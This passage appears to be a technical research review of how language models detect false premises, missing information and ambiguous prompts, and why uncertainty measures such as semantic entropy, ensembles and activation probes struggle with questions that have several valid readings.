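Direct contradictions were the easiest to catch, and DeepSeek V3 reported over 55% of them without the instruction. Mistakes in a solution that the model had to finish were the hardest to catch. V3's overall rate also fell from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

Some of the failures didn't affect the answer. In a problem about a salon, the user's partial solution calculated a 20% discount on $75 as $30 but then subtracted $15. DeepSeek V3 used $15 and reached the correct total, but this counted as a failure because it hadn't mentioned the error. A student would want to know about the error, but someone who only needs the price might not. The critique rates also cover only flawed problems, so a model that wrongly reported errors in sound problems would not score lower.

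### Reasoning models that notice a gap and still answer

Fan and colleagues studied missing premises in more detail. They removed a necessary condition from 582 school mathematics problems and 58 competition problems, paired 300 short stories with questions that belonged to other stories, and generated 50 formulas with undefined variables. They counted a reply as abstaining if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information, and they used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

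On the 582 school problems, DeepSeek R1 abstained only 16.5% of the time. Its replies averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the intact problems. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, abstained on 46.9% and wrote about 200 tokens either way. However, OpenAI's o1 abstained most often, on 55.7%, so training a model to reason doesn't always make it abstain less.

The researchers also had GPT-4o read the reasoning step by step and mark where a model first doubted that the problem was solvable. R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average at the second step of about 54. On the undefined formulas it expressed doubt every time but abstained on 6%. Given only the prompt "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. Some of the doubts may be passing remarks that a model would also make about a sound problem, so R1 probably identified what was missing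 in fewer than 95.5% of its responses.

Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct final answers without adequately limiting length. After they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on just 50 of R1's responses to the formulas, it wrote longer replies and abstained less. The experiment shows that a model can easily pick up the habit by imitation, but doesn't test how R1 acquired it. R1 also invents missing goals. When prompts described in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) didn't state what to calculate, R1 made up a goal in the first paragraph of its reasoning and then solved for it.

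If models detect that information is missing but answer anyway, training them to state early whether a question is answerable should help. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trains models to do this before they start solving the question. After this training, the models abstained almost every time they detected missing information.

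### Results on newer models

Newer models still miss many false premises, especially when the premise is part of a routine task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested models on 300 false claims, each on its own and again inside a routine task. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Error Correction on 300 False Premises*, which lists results under these two conditions, GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims on their own but only 10.0% inside a task. The rates were 99.0% and 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 98.7% and 79.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Testing claims only on their own can therefore greatly overestimate how often a model corrects them in ordinary work.

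How strongly a question presupposes a false claim can affect how well a model handles it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 20B, with reasoning off, handled 72.7% of false claims correctly when the question presupposed nothing and 15.5% when it presupposed the claim most strongly. With medium reasoning, the rates were 78.8% and 29.6%. Reasoning helped at every level of presupposition but did not prevent the decline.

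Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a test in which reasoning was less useful. BullshitBench v2 contains 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary. Across 88 model configurations, the share of replies that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 reached 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. For several model families, turning reasoning on lowered the rate. Perhaps extra reasoning helps a model recall a fact that refutes a false claim, but with a nonsense question there is no such fact to recall, and the model uses the reasoning to construct an interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the replies, but that alone is unlikely to explain the large spread between models.

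Even strong models have difficulty with false premises in specialist subjects. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) contains 350 questions about quantum computing with false premises. One such premise is that Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring whole numbers, solves every problem in a class considered very hard. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 79.7% of open-ended questions without false premises. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the figures were 64.9% and 81.4%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises in Anthropic's own test, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

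*RPCBench* (2026) also measures false alarms. It tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, each with a sound and a flawed version. The models detected the flaw in 49.5% of the flawed requests and wrongly reported a flaw in 0.55% of the sound ones. Left to themselves, models thus seem much more likely to accept a flawed premise than to reject a sound one.

A prompt can also be flawed because its image doesn't match its text. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested 14 models that accept images and found that they had limited ability to criticize flawed inputs without being told to, particularly when the visual flaw was subtle.

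### Checking the premises before answering

One remedy is to check a question against a source of facts before the model answers it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, do this with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between two things. Applied to the question about Spielberg, their method would work as follows:

1. A language model turns the question into a logical form, such as Directed("Steven Spielberg", "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone").
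2. A search program, called a retriever, looks for the closest matching fact in the graph, which here might be that the film's director is Chris Columbus.
3. A language model compares the two and decides whether the question contains a false premise.
4. If it does, the system adds a note saying so to the question, and the model answers this new version.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no questions about films and other works of art. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, caught 44% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound questions. With the best retriever and logical forms, it caught 94% and wrongly flagged about 1%. With the same retriever and the questions' original wording, it caught 89% and wrongly flagged 13%. Retrieval therefore accounted for most of the extra detections, while the logical form mainly reduced false alarms.

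The effect on the final answers was smaller. Average accuracy across six models rose from 88.9% to 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 92.4%, but just warning the model that the question might contain a false premise also raised it to 92.4%. The detection rates imply that about six in seven questions in the detection test had false premises. If the answering test had the same mix, always answering "No" would have scored about 86%.

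The method depends on retrieving the right fact. With a different retriever, it caught only 9% of the false premises in the same questions. When Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini lengthen 105 questions, the method with the previously best retriever detected 98% of the false premises but also wrongly flagged 53% of the sound questions.

The system can also mistake a missing fact for a false premise. One test question asks whether *The Dark Knight* won at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards, and the system retrieved the fact that it had won at the 81st Academy Awards. The system correctly flagged a false premise, but the retrieved fact doesn't prove the premise false, since a film can win at both. The system would reject a true premise by the same reasoning whenever the graph lacked the fact that supports it. An error in the graph could also lead the system to flag a sound question. The note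 the system adds doesn't specify which premise is wrong or what the correct fact is.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that this weakness affects premise checking in general. Across four sets of questions, methods that caught more false premises usually rejected more true ones too. To find the cause, they gave the fact-checking step a correct list of the questions' presuppositions to judge. On synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

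False alarms add up because most questions have no false premises. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and judged that about 13 had false premises. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include 130 with false premises and 870 without. If a checker were as accurate on these as on synthetic questions, it would correctly flag 122 of the 130 and wrongly flag 206 of the 870, so 63% of its objections would be mistaken.

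When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this 13% share, answering directly without any check scored best. But their scoring treats accepting a falsehood and making an unnecessary correction as equally bad. If a patient has a false belief about cancer treatment, accepting it could do much more harm than an unnecessary correction would. They acknowledge that false premises may also be more common in medicine.

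### What confidence and activations reveal

Few studies measure uncertainty scores on false-premise prompts. The most direct is Wagner's *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which used questions posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Wagner sampled 500 questions with a false presupposition and 500 without, and tested how well various signals separated the two groups in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

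| Signal | AUROC, range across five models |
|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Model's estimate that it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model's estimate that its answer is true | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premises are sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question, without any model | 0.59 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

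These models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones, so using confidence to tell the two apart was close to guessing. Wagner did not test semantic entropy, which might help when a model's invented answers vary.

Confidence fell when the false premise involved something unfamiliar. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, confidence distinguished questions about invented countries from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. A false claim about a familiar subject is less likely to lower the model's confidence.

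The activations contained more information than any of the outputs. The last row of the table comes from a simple probe that takes the difference between the average activations for the two groups of questions and measures how far a new question lies along that direction. Wagner's probes read the activations at the end of the prompt instead of averaging over all tokens, so they avoid the dilution that may have let Zhang and colleagues' ambiguity probes detect question length. Both groups of questions also came from the same forum, and telling them apart by wording alone scored only 0.59. On an older benchmark, probes scored 0.97 to 0.99 at detecting unanswerable questions, but wording alone scored 0.87, which suggests that much of the probes' apparent success came from how the questions were written.

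Other research looks for the parts of a model that cause it to accept a premise. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) identifies attention heads that focus on nearby words and disregard whether the subject and object of a claim belong together. Its method, FAITH, disables these heads to reduce false answers. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) studies prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels, and finds heads in the later layers that copy those labels. Removing these heads reduced this copying, while removing random heads barely improved accuracy.

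*Knowing but Not Correcting* argues that models detect false claims but fail to correct them when selecting a response. In the open models it examined, putting a false claim inside a task reduced attention to the claim in the early layers, and the output shifted towards compliance in the middle layers. The high correction rates for isolated claims suggest that the models have the relevant knowledge. But reduced attention could also mean that the model checks the claim less thoroughly, so the attention patterns alone don't show where the failure occurs.

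Wagner tested whether a probe could make a model's objections more selective. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspect, and the rates fell to 42% and 14%. Giving it for the same number of randomly chosen questions produced rates of 26% and 20%.

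Half the questions in the test set had false premises. With the probe, 75% of the objections were justified, compared with 56% when every question came with the instruction. If only 13% of questions had false premises, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, those figures would fall to about 31% and 16%. A justified objection may still include a wrong correction. When Llama received the instruction on every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the false premises, though it may have missed some correct objections.

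## Why common uncertainty scores miss ambiguous inputs

A false premise about a familiar subject can leave a model's confidence almost unchanged. An ambiguous prompt usually raises the measured uncertainty, but often by too little, and the score doesn't indicate the cause. Tomov and colleagues proved part of the reason and extended the work in a January 2026 version. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answer distribution p from the true one, p*.

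### Why entropy works for questions with one right answer

If a question has a single right answer, p* puts all its weight on that answer, and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because the higher the entropy, the less probability any one answer can have. Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50 nats. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.22 nats if the likelier answer is right and 1.61 nats if the other one is. With an even split, the entropy rises to 0.69 nats, and the epistemic uncertainty is also 0.69 nats whichever answer is right.

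Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen. An entropy of 0.056 nats or less means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.99. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 0.01, and the model's loss on the question is at least −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. A model with an average loss of 0.2 nats can't make many errors of this size. If 80% of its predictions are this confident, the share of them that are wrong is at most

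0.2 / (4.6 × 0.8) = 0.05.

For a model with an average loss of 2 nats, the same calculation gives 54%, so the guarantee is useful only for accurate models. For those models, the guarantee explains why semantic entropy does well on trivia questions, which mostly have one right answer.

### Why no score based on p alone can work for the rest

Both guarantees disappear once the truth can be spread over several answers. Suppose a model asked when the *Harry Potter* film came out gives the cinema release and the premiere a probability of 0.5 each. If half the people who ask want each date, then p* = (0.5, 0.5) and

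KL(p* ‖ p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

If everyone who asks wants the cinema release, then p* = (1, 0) and

KL(p* ‖ p) = 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it is the same too. This applies to entropy, the share of the most common answer and any future formula.

The argument works for every p. If p* equals p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If p* puts all the probability on the model's least likely answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln p_min, where p_min is the probability the model gives that answer. With K answers, p_min is at most 1/K, so −ln p_min is at least ln K. For a confident-looking p of (0.9, 0.1), the epistemic uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 2.30 nats.

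A model with lower entropy can even have higher epistemic uncertainty. Suppose users are split evenly between the two dates. A model that answers (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.69 nats and no epistemic uncertainty, while a model that answers (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.33 nats and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.51. If developers knew that the truth was evenly spread, they could treat lower entropy as a sign of higher epistemic uncertainty, but as Tomov and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance how spread out the truth is.

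The proof shows that a score can fail for some p*, but not how often this happens in practice. It also covers only functions of p, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the wording of the question, the model's activations or the answers to altered prompts.

### Why disagreement between models fails too

The ensemble form measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models, using mutual information, which can never exceed the entropy of the models' average prediction. Strong disagreement therefore implies high entropy. If a question has one right answer, high entropy also implies high epistemic uncertainty.

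When a question has several right answers, disagreement between models is not a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. Say users are evenly split between wanting a film's premiere date and its cinema date. If one model always gives the premiere date and another always gives the cinema date, they disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction of (0.5, 0.5) exactly matches the truth. If both models answer (0.9, 0.1), their mutual information, which measures disagreement, is zero, although the epistemic uncertainty is 0.51 nats.

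Strong disagreement between the models is a failure only if one judges their average prediction. Each model alone would always give half of the users the wrong date, so the disagreement is a fair warning to someone who plans to use just one. A lack of disagreement is more worrying, because models trained on similar text may well favor the same reading.

*Uncovering Confident Failures* uses disagreement among several language models of similar size to catch wrong answers that one model repeats in every sample. This would help with an ambiguous question only if the models answered different readings of it, and the method would then count their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

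### A test with estimated answer distributions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They started from AmbigQA and from MAQA, a set of questions with several right answers that Yang, Yoo and Lee published in 2025. They then built the test sets AmbigQA* and MAQA* in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question to ask for one answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
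2. GPT-4.1 mini also picked a keyword, and a search program found passages in English Wikipedia that contained both the keyword and one of the answers.
3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage actually stated the fact.
4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability in p*.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29 and an entropy of 1.1 nats. The researchers dropped questions if any answer had no passages, leaving 468 in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*. The average entropy of p* was 1.11 nats in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*.

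They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each with and without instruction tuning, and estimated p from 30 sampled answers per question. They judged each score by its concordance, the chance that it ranks a question with higher epistemic uncertainty above one with lower uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the range across the six models. TriviaQA is the dataset with one right answer per question.

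| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe with a small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

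Every score did worse when questions had several right answers. Ensembles, which had the most consistent results on TriviaQA, dropped the most and did no better than chance on MAQA*. The scores also got worse as the entropy of p* rose. When answers were most evenly spread, many scores ranked the questions in the wrong order more often than not, which matches the reversal in the film example.

Tomov and colleagues conclude from the probes' results that the activations contain no information about epistemic uncertainty beyond what is in p. This evidence is weaker than the proof because each probe on MAQA* had only about 310 training questions for thousands of activation values, so a better probe might find more information.

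Tomov and colleagues describe the scores as close to random, a description that fits MAQA* better than AmbigQA*. They also tested how well semantic entropy separated questions with more than 0.41 nats of epistemic uncertainty from the rest. For Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC was 0.95 on TriviaQA, 0.54 on MAQA* and 0.78 on AmbigQA*. They attribute the AmbigQA* result largely to the dataset's many questions on which one answer dominates p*.

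The problem was worse for larger models. Semantic entropy's concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA between the smallest Gemma 3 model (1B) and the largest (27B), but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. A small model that knows none of the answers makes many different guesses, so its entropy and epistemic uncertainty are both high, whereas a larger model may give varied answers because it knows several right ones. These models are all small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect that scale alone will fix the problem.

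Instruction tuning caused another problem. In the tuned models, entropy was zero for most questions, even those with several right answers. These scores depend on variation between answers, so they can't detect ambiguity when a model gives the same answer 30 times.

### What the Wikipedia counts measure

The choice of text collection made little difference to these results. When Tomov and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with two large collections of training text, semantic entropy for Gemma 3 12B on MAQA* had concordances of 0.55 and 0.53 with the two collections, compared with 0.55 with Wikipedia.

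A more serious doubt is whether a model should match these frequencies at all. If a user asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, a model that always says "Elsa" is always right. But p* gives Anna a probability of 0.33. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to a right answer that never appears in the samples, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9 nats. That is higher than the 0.69 nats of a model that answers a single-answer question correctly only half the time, even though the model that says "Elsa" makes no mistakes.

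The MAQA* results therefore show that the scores do not predict how far a model departs from the frequencies in text, but the scores may still predict wrong answers.

The question about *Frozen* is also clear, so it tests output variability rather than uncertainty from the input. Tomov and colleagues' proof still applies to ambiguous prompts because it only requires that p* can be spread over several answers, but their measurements are harder to generalize to such prompts.

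### Several valid answers inflate uncertainty, ambiguous prompts deflate it

*Why Don't You Know?* separates the two effects with its 539 matched triplets of single-answer, several-answer and ambiguous questions. It tests 16 uncertainty scores on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1.

Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one discards answers in order, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under this curve, then

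PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random),

where A_random comes from discarding answers at random and A_perfect from discarding all the wrong answers first. For example, areas of 0.80 for the score, 0.70 for random order and 0.90 for perfect order give a PRR of 0.5. A PRR of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative one is worse. The researchers stopped the curve after discarding 75% of the answers.

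A reply to an ambiguous question counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. Nearly every reply failed this test, so the researchers mixed the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones. The table shows PRRs averaged over the five models. Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's main answer.

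| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

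All 16 scores performed worse on average in every setting, but for opposite reasons. Having several valid answers inflates uncertainty. If a question has N equally good answers and the model splits its probability equally among them, each answer has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of ln N. With ten desert animals to choose from, each correct answer has an uncertainty of 2.30 nats, which makes it look like a wrong one.

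When a prompt is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading and answer it consistently, so its uncertainty is lower than when it gets a clear question wrong.

"Deflated" here means low compared with wrong answers, not with right ones. The published figures are enough to calculate the difference for the three models that never asked for clarification. In each pair of columns in the table, the first gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones on clear questions, and the second gives the AUROC for ranking ambiguous questions above clear questions that the model answered correctly.

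| Model | Semantic entropy, wrong answers | Semantic entropy, ambiguous questions | Verbalized confidence, wrong answers | Verbalized confidence, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The scores therefore detect some ambiguity. An ambiguous question had higher semantic entropy than a correctly answered clear one about seven times in ten. But a threshold chosen to catch wrong answers would usually miss a larger share of ambiguous questions than of wrong answers. The gap is largest for GPT-4.1's verbalized confidence, which was excellent at identifying wrong answers but mediocre at identifying ambiguous questions. This may be because the model assumes one reading of a question and judges its answer only under that reading.

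The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of ambiguous questions, and three of the five never did. However, the prompt told them to give only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages asking. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary conversation. The instruction may also have made the models more likely to settle on one reading.

The effect of several valid answers depended strongly on the model. Semantic entropy's PRR fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B, but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a smaller model may know only one valid answer and keep giving it. This fits Tomov and colleagues' results for Gemma models of different sizes. The agreement is informative because *Why Don't You Know?* judges answers as right or wrong and doesn't use text frequencies.

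Whether a question asks for one valid answer or all of them may also matter. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Yang, Yoo and Lee found entropy and agreement between samples to be robust on the original MAQA questions, where models had to list all the valid answers at once. A complete list is in effect a single right answer, so a model that has learned it should vary less between samples.

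*Why Don't You Know?* includes a smaller test of two reasoning models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The test uses only the five scores that don't need token probabilities, and the table shows three of them. The similarity-based estimate is a rough count of the different meanings in the sampled answers, based on how similar the answers are to one another.

| Model | Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
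|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Similarity-based estimate | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.4 | Number of distinct meanings | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.355 |
| GPT-5.4 | Verbalized confidence | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5.6 | Similarity-based estimate | 0.506 | 0.314 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5.6 | Number of distinct meanings | 0.340 | −0.029 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.6 | Verbalized confidence | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |

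So the problem persists in much stronger models. On GPT-5.6, counting distinct meanings was slightly worse than chance for questions with several right answers. When the test included ambiguous questions, verbalized confidence was the best of the five scores for both newer models, but not for GPT-4.1. Newer models may be better at detecting unclear questions when they rate their own answers, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

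### Iterative prompting

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues published iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several right answers. Because the method changes the prompt, Tomov and colleagues' proof does not rule it out. Suggesting one possible answer in the prompt should shift the model's output toward that answer only if the model has not learned the possible answers.

The method samples an answer, adds it to the prompt as a possible answer and repeats the question. It computes the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how much the later answer depends on the earlier one. Suppose the model gives each of the film's two dates half the time. If it still does so whichever date the prompt suggests, the mutual information is zero, and the method attributes the variation to the question. If the model always repeats the suggested date, the mutual information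 is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the method attributes the variation to missing knowledge.

In Tomov and colleagues' test, iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy. Its concordance was 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA* and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA*. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found it much worse than semantic entropy at predicting errors on AmbigQA, with a PRR of 0.014 compared with 0.421 for Qwen3 14B. On TriviaQA, its PRR was 0.747 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.204 for Qwen3 14B.

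Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models respond when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. Ambiguous prompts may cause another problem. A suggested answer of 4 November 2001 is evidence that the user means the premiere, so a model that has learned both dates could reasonably switch to that reading. The method would wrongly count the switch as a lack of knowledge.

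### Adding an ambiguity signal to the score

Another approach is to keep the usual scores and supply the missing information separately. Staliūnaitė and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. They also train two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combine them as

error score = (1 − a) × E_clear + a × E_ambiguous.

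Suppose that when semantic entropy is high, the predictor for clear questions gives an error score of 2 and the predictor for ambiguous questions gives −1. If a, the weight on the predictor for ambiguous questions, is 0.6, the combined score is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. High entropy is therefore a strong sign of error only when the question seems clear.

Common uncertainty scores detect ambiguity poorly, so a separate signal is needed. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, while activations from a middle layer reached 0.73. Even 0.73 is well below what one would expect from the accuracies of over 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their ambiguity probes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that those probes compared original questions with rewritten ones, which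 differ systematically in wording. Their own test used original questions for both groups, so 0.73 is probably more realistic.

The table shows PRRs for Qwen3 14B on two of their test sets. The AmbigQA labels come from human annotators, while another language model labelled the TriviaQA questions as underspecified or not.

| Test set | Uncertainty score | Score alone | With the labels | With predicted ambiguity |
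|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores combined | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | All six scores combined | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Adding predicted ambiguity raised semantic entropy's PRR by 0.09 on AmbigQA and 0.12 on TriviaQA. The gain was much smaller when the error predictor already had all six scores. A variant that adds a penalty for ambiguity did somewhat better on TriviaQA, raising the PRR of the combined scores to 0.813.

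Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels, even though the classifier is far from perfect, with an AUROC for this model of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But the classifier also uses the model's activations and statistics about the sampled answers, which may help to predict errors directly. The results for iterative prompting on TriviaQA support this explanation, because the labels didn't help at all while the classifier nearly tripled the PRR. The gains from the labels, at most 0.05 in the table, are probably a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. The researchers also tuned their models on the same questions they used for testing, which may have made all the trained predictors look better.

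The reported gains are much larger on a third test set, which consists of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. If a question was ambiguous, either answer counted as right, so one could tell from the labels alone that most of the answers were right. This result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary ambiguous questions.

In one of their examples, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two valid answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the game stops getting harder. The system predicted a 73.8% chance of error using semantic entropy alone, and 0.0% when it also used the ambiguity signal. A low prediction is desirable in this test because an answer counts as right if it fits any valid reading. *Why Don't You Know?* counts a direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so a good score there should be high. A user who wanted the other number would also prefer to be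 asked. A single score cannot be both low because the answer fits one reading and high because the user may have meant another, so a system that has to decide when to ask needs a separate estimate of ambiguity.

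## Estimating ambiguity by clarifying the prompt in several ways

A model asked when the *Harry Potter* film came out may give the cinema date every time. The semantic entropy of its answers is then zero, although the question has two readings. To expose the other reading, one can write each reading as a separate prompt and check whether the model's answers differ. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* turned this idea into a measure. Tomov and colleagues' proof covers only scores computed from the answers to one prompt, so it does not rule this method out.

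### How input clarification ensembling works

The method has four steps:

1. A language model, the generator, writes clarifications of the prompt, such as "When did the film open in US cinemas?" and "When did the film premiere in London?" If it finds no ambiguity, it leaves the prompt as it is.
2. The model under test answers each clarified prompt several times.
3. A language model groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in each group gives one distribution per clarification.
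4. The average of these distributions is the overall distribution q(Y|X), where X is the prompt and Y the answer.

If C stands for the clarification, the entropy of the overall distribution splits into two terms:

H(q(Y|X)) = I(Y; C|X) + E[H(q(Y|X, C))].

The first term is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification. It measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received, so the researchers interpret it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The second term is the average entropy of the answers to a clarified prompt. A good clarification leaves no ambiguity, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty mostly to gaps in the model's knowledge.

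Suppose the generator writes the two clarifications above and gives them equal weight. The model sometimes answers 11 November, which is wrong under both readings.

| Prompt | 16 November | 4 November | 11 November | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema release | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| London premiere | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.067 |

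The remaining uncertainty is the average of 0.325 and 0.673, or 0.499 nats. Subtracting it from the total of 1.067 leaves 0.568 nats for ambiguity. Two equally weighted clarifications can contribute at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The value here is lower because the model gives the same wrong date under both readings.

The formula is the same as for an ensemble of models, with clarifications in place of models, but the labels are swapped. Disagreement counts as aleatoric uncertainty instead of epistemic, and the average entropy counts as roughly epistemic instead of aleatoric. Training pushes every model in an ensemble towards the true distribution, so any remaining disagreement suggests missing knowledge, whereas clarifying pushes every prompt towards a single reading, so disagreement across clarified prompts suggests that the original had several readings.

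### The original tests

The researchers tested the method on GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, with ten answers per prompt. They used 200 questions from AmbigQA and a new dataset, AmbigInst, which has 15 ambiguous and 10 clear instructions, each with about 15 inputs. One ambiguous instruction is to sort the objects in a table in ascending order, when the table lists size, weight and price. The scores below are AUROCs for telling ambiguous prompts from clear ones.

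| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Model's estimate that the prompt is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Ambiguity term, clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 | not tested |
| Ambiguity term, clarifications from a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Ambiguity term, clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Replacing generated clarifications with the human-written ones in AmbigQA raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.898 with the same answering model, so the quality of the clarifications was the main limit on the method. The 0.898 should be treated as an upper bound, because the same annotators wrote the clarifications and the labels. Generated clarifications did better on AmbigInst, where the ambiguities are explicit, whereas clarifying the film question requires the knowledge that the London premiere was on a different day.

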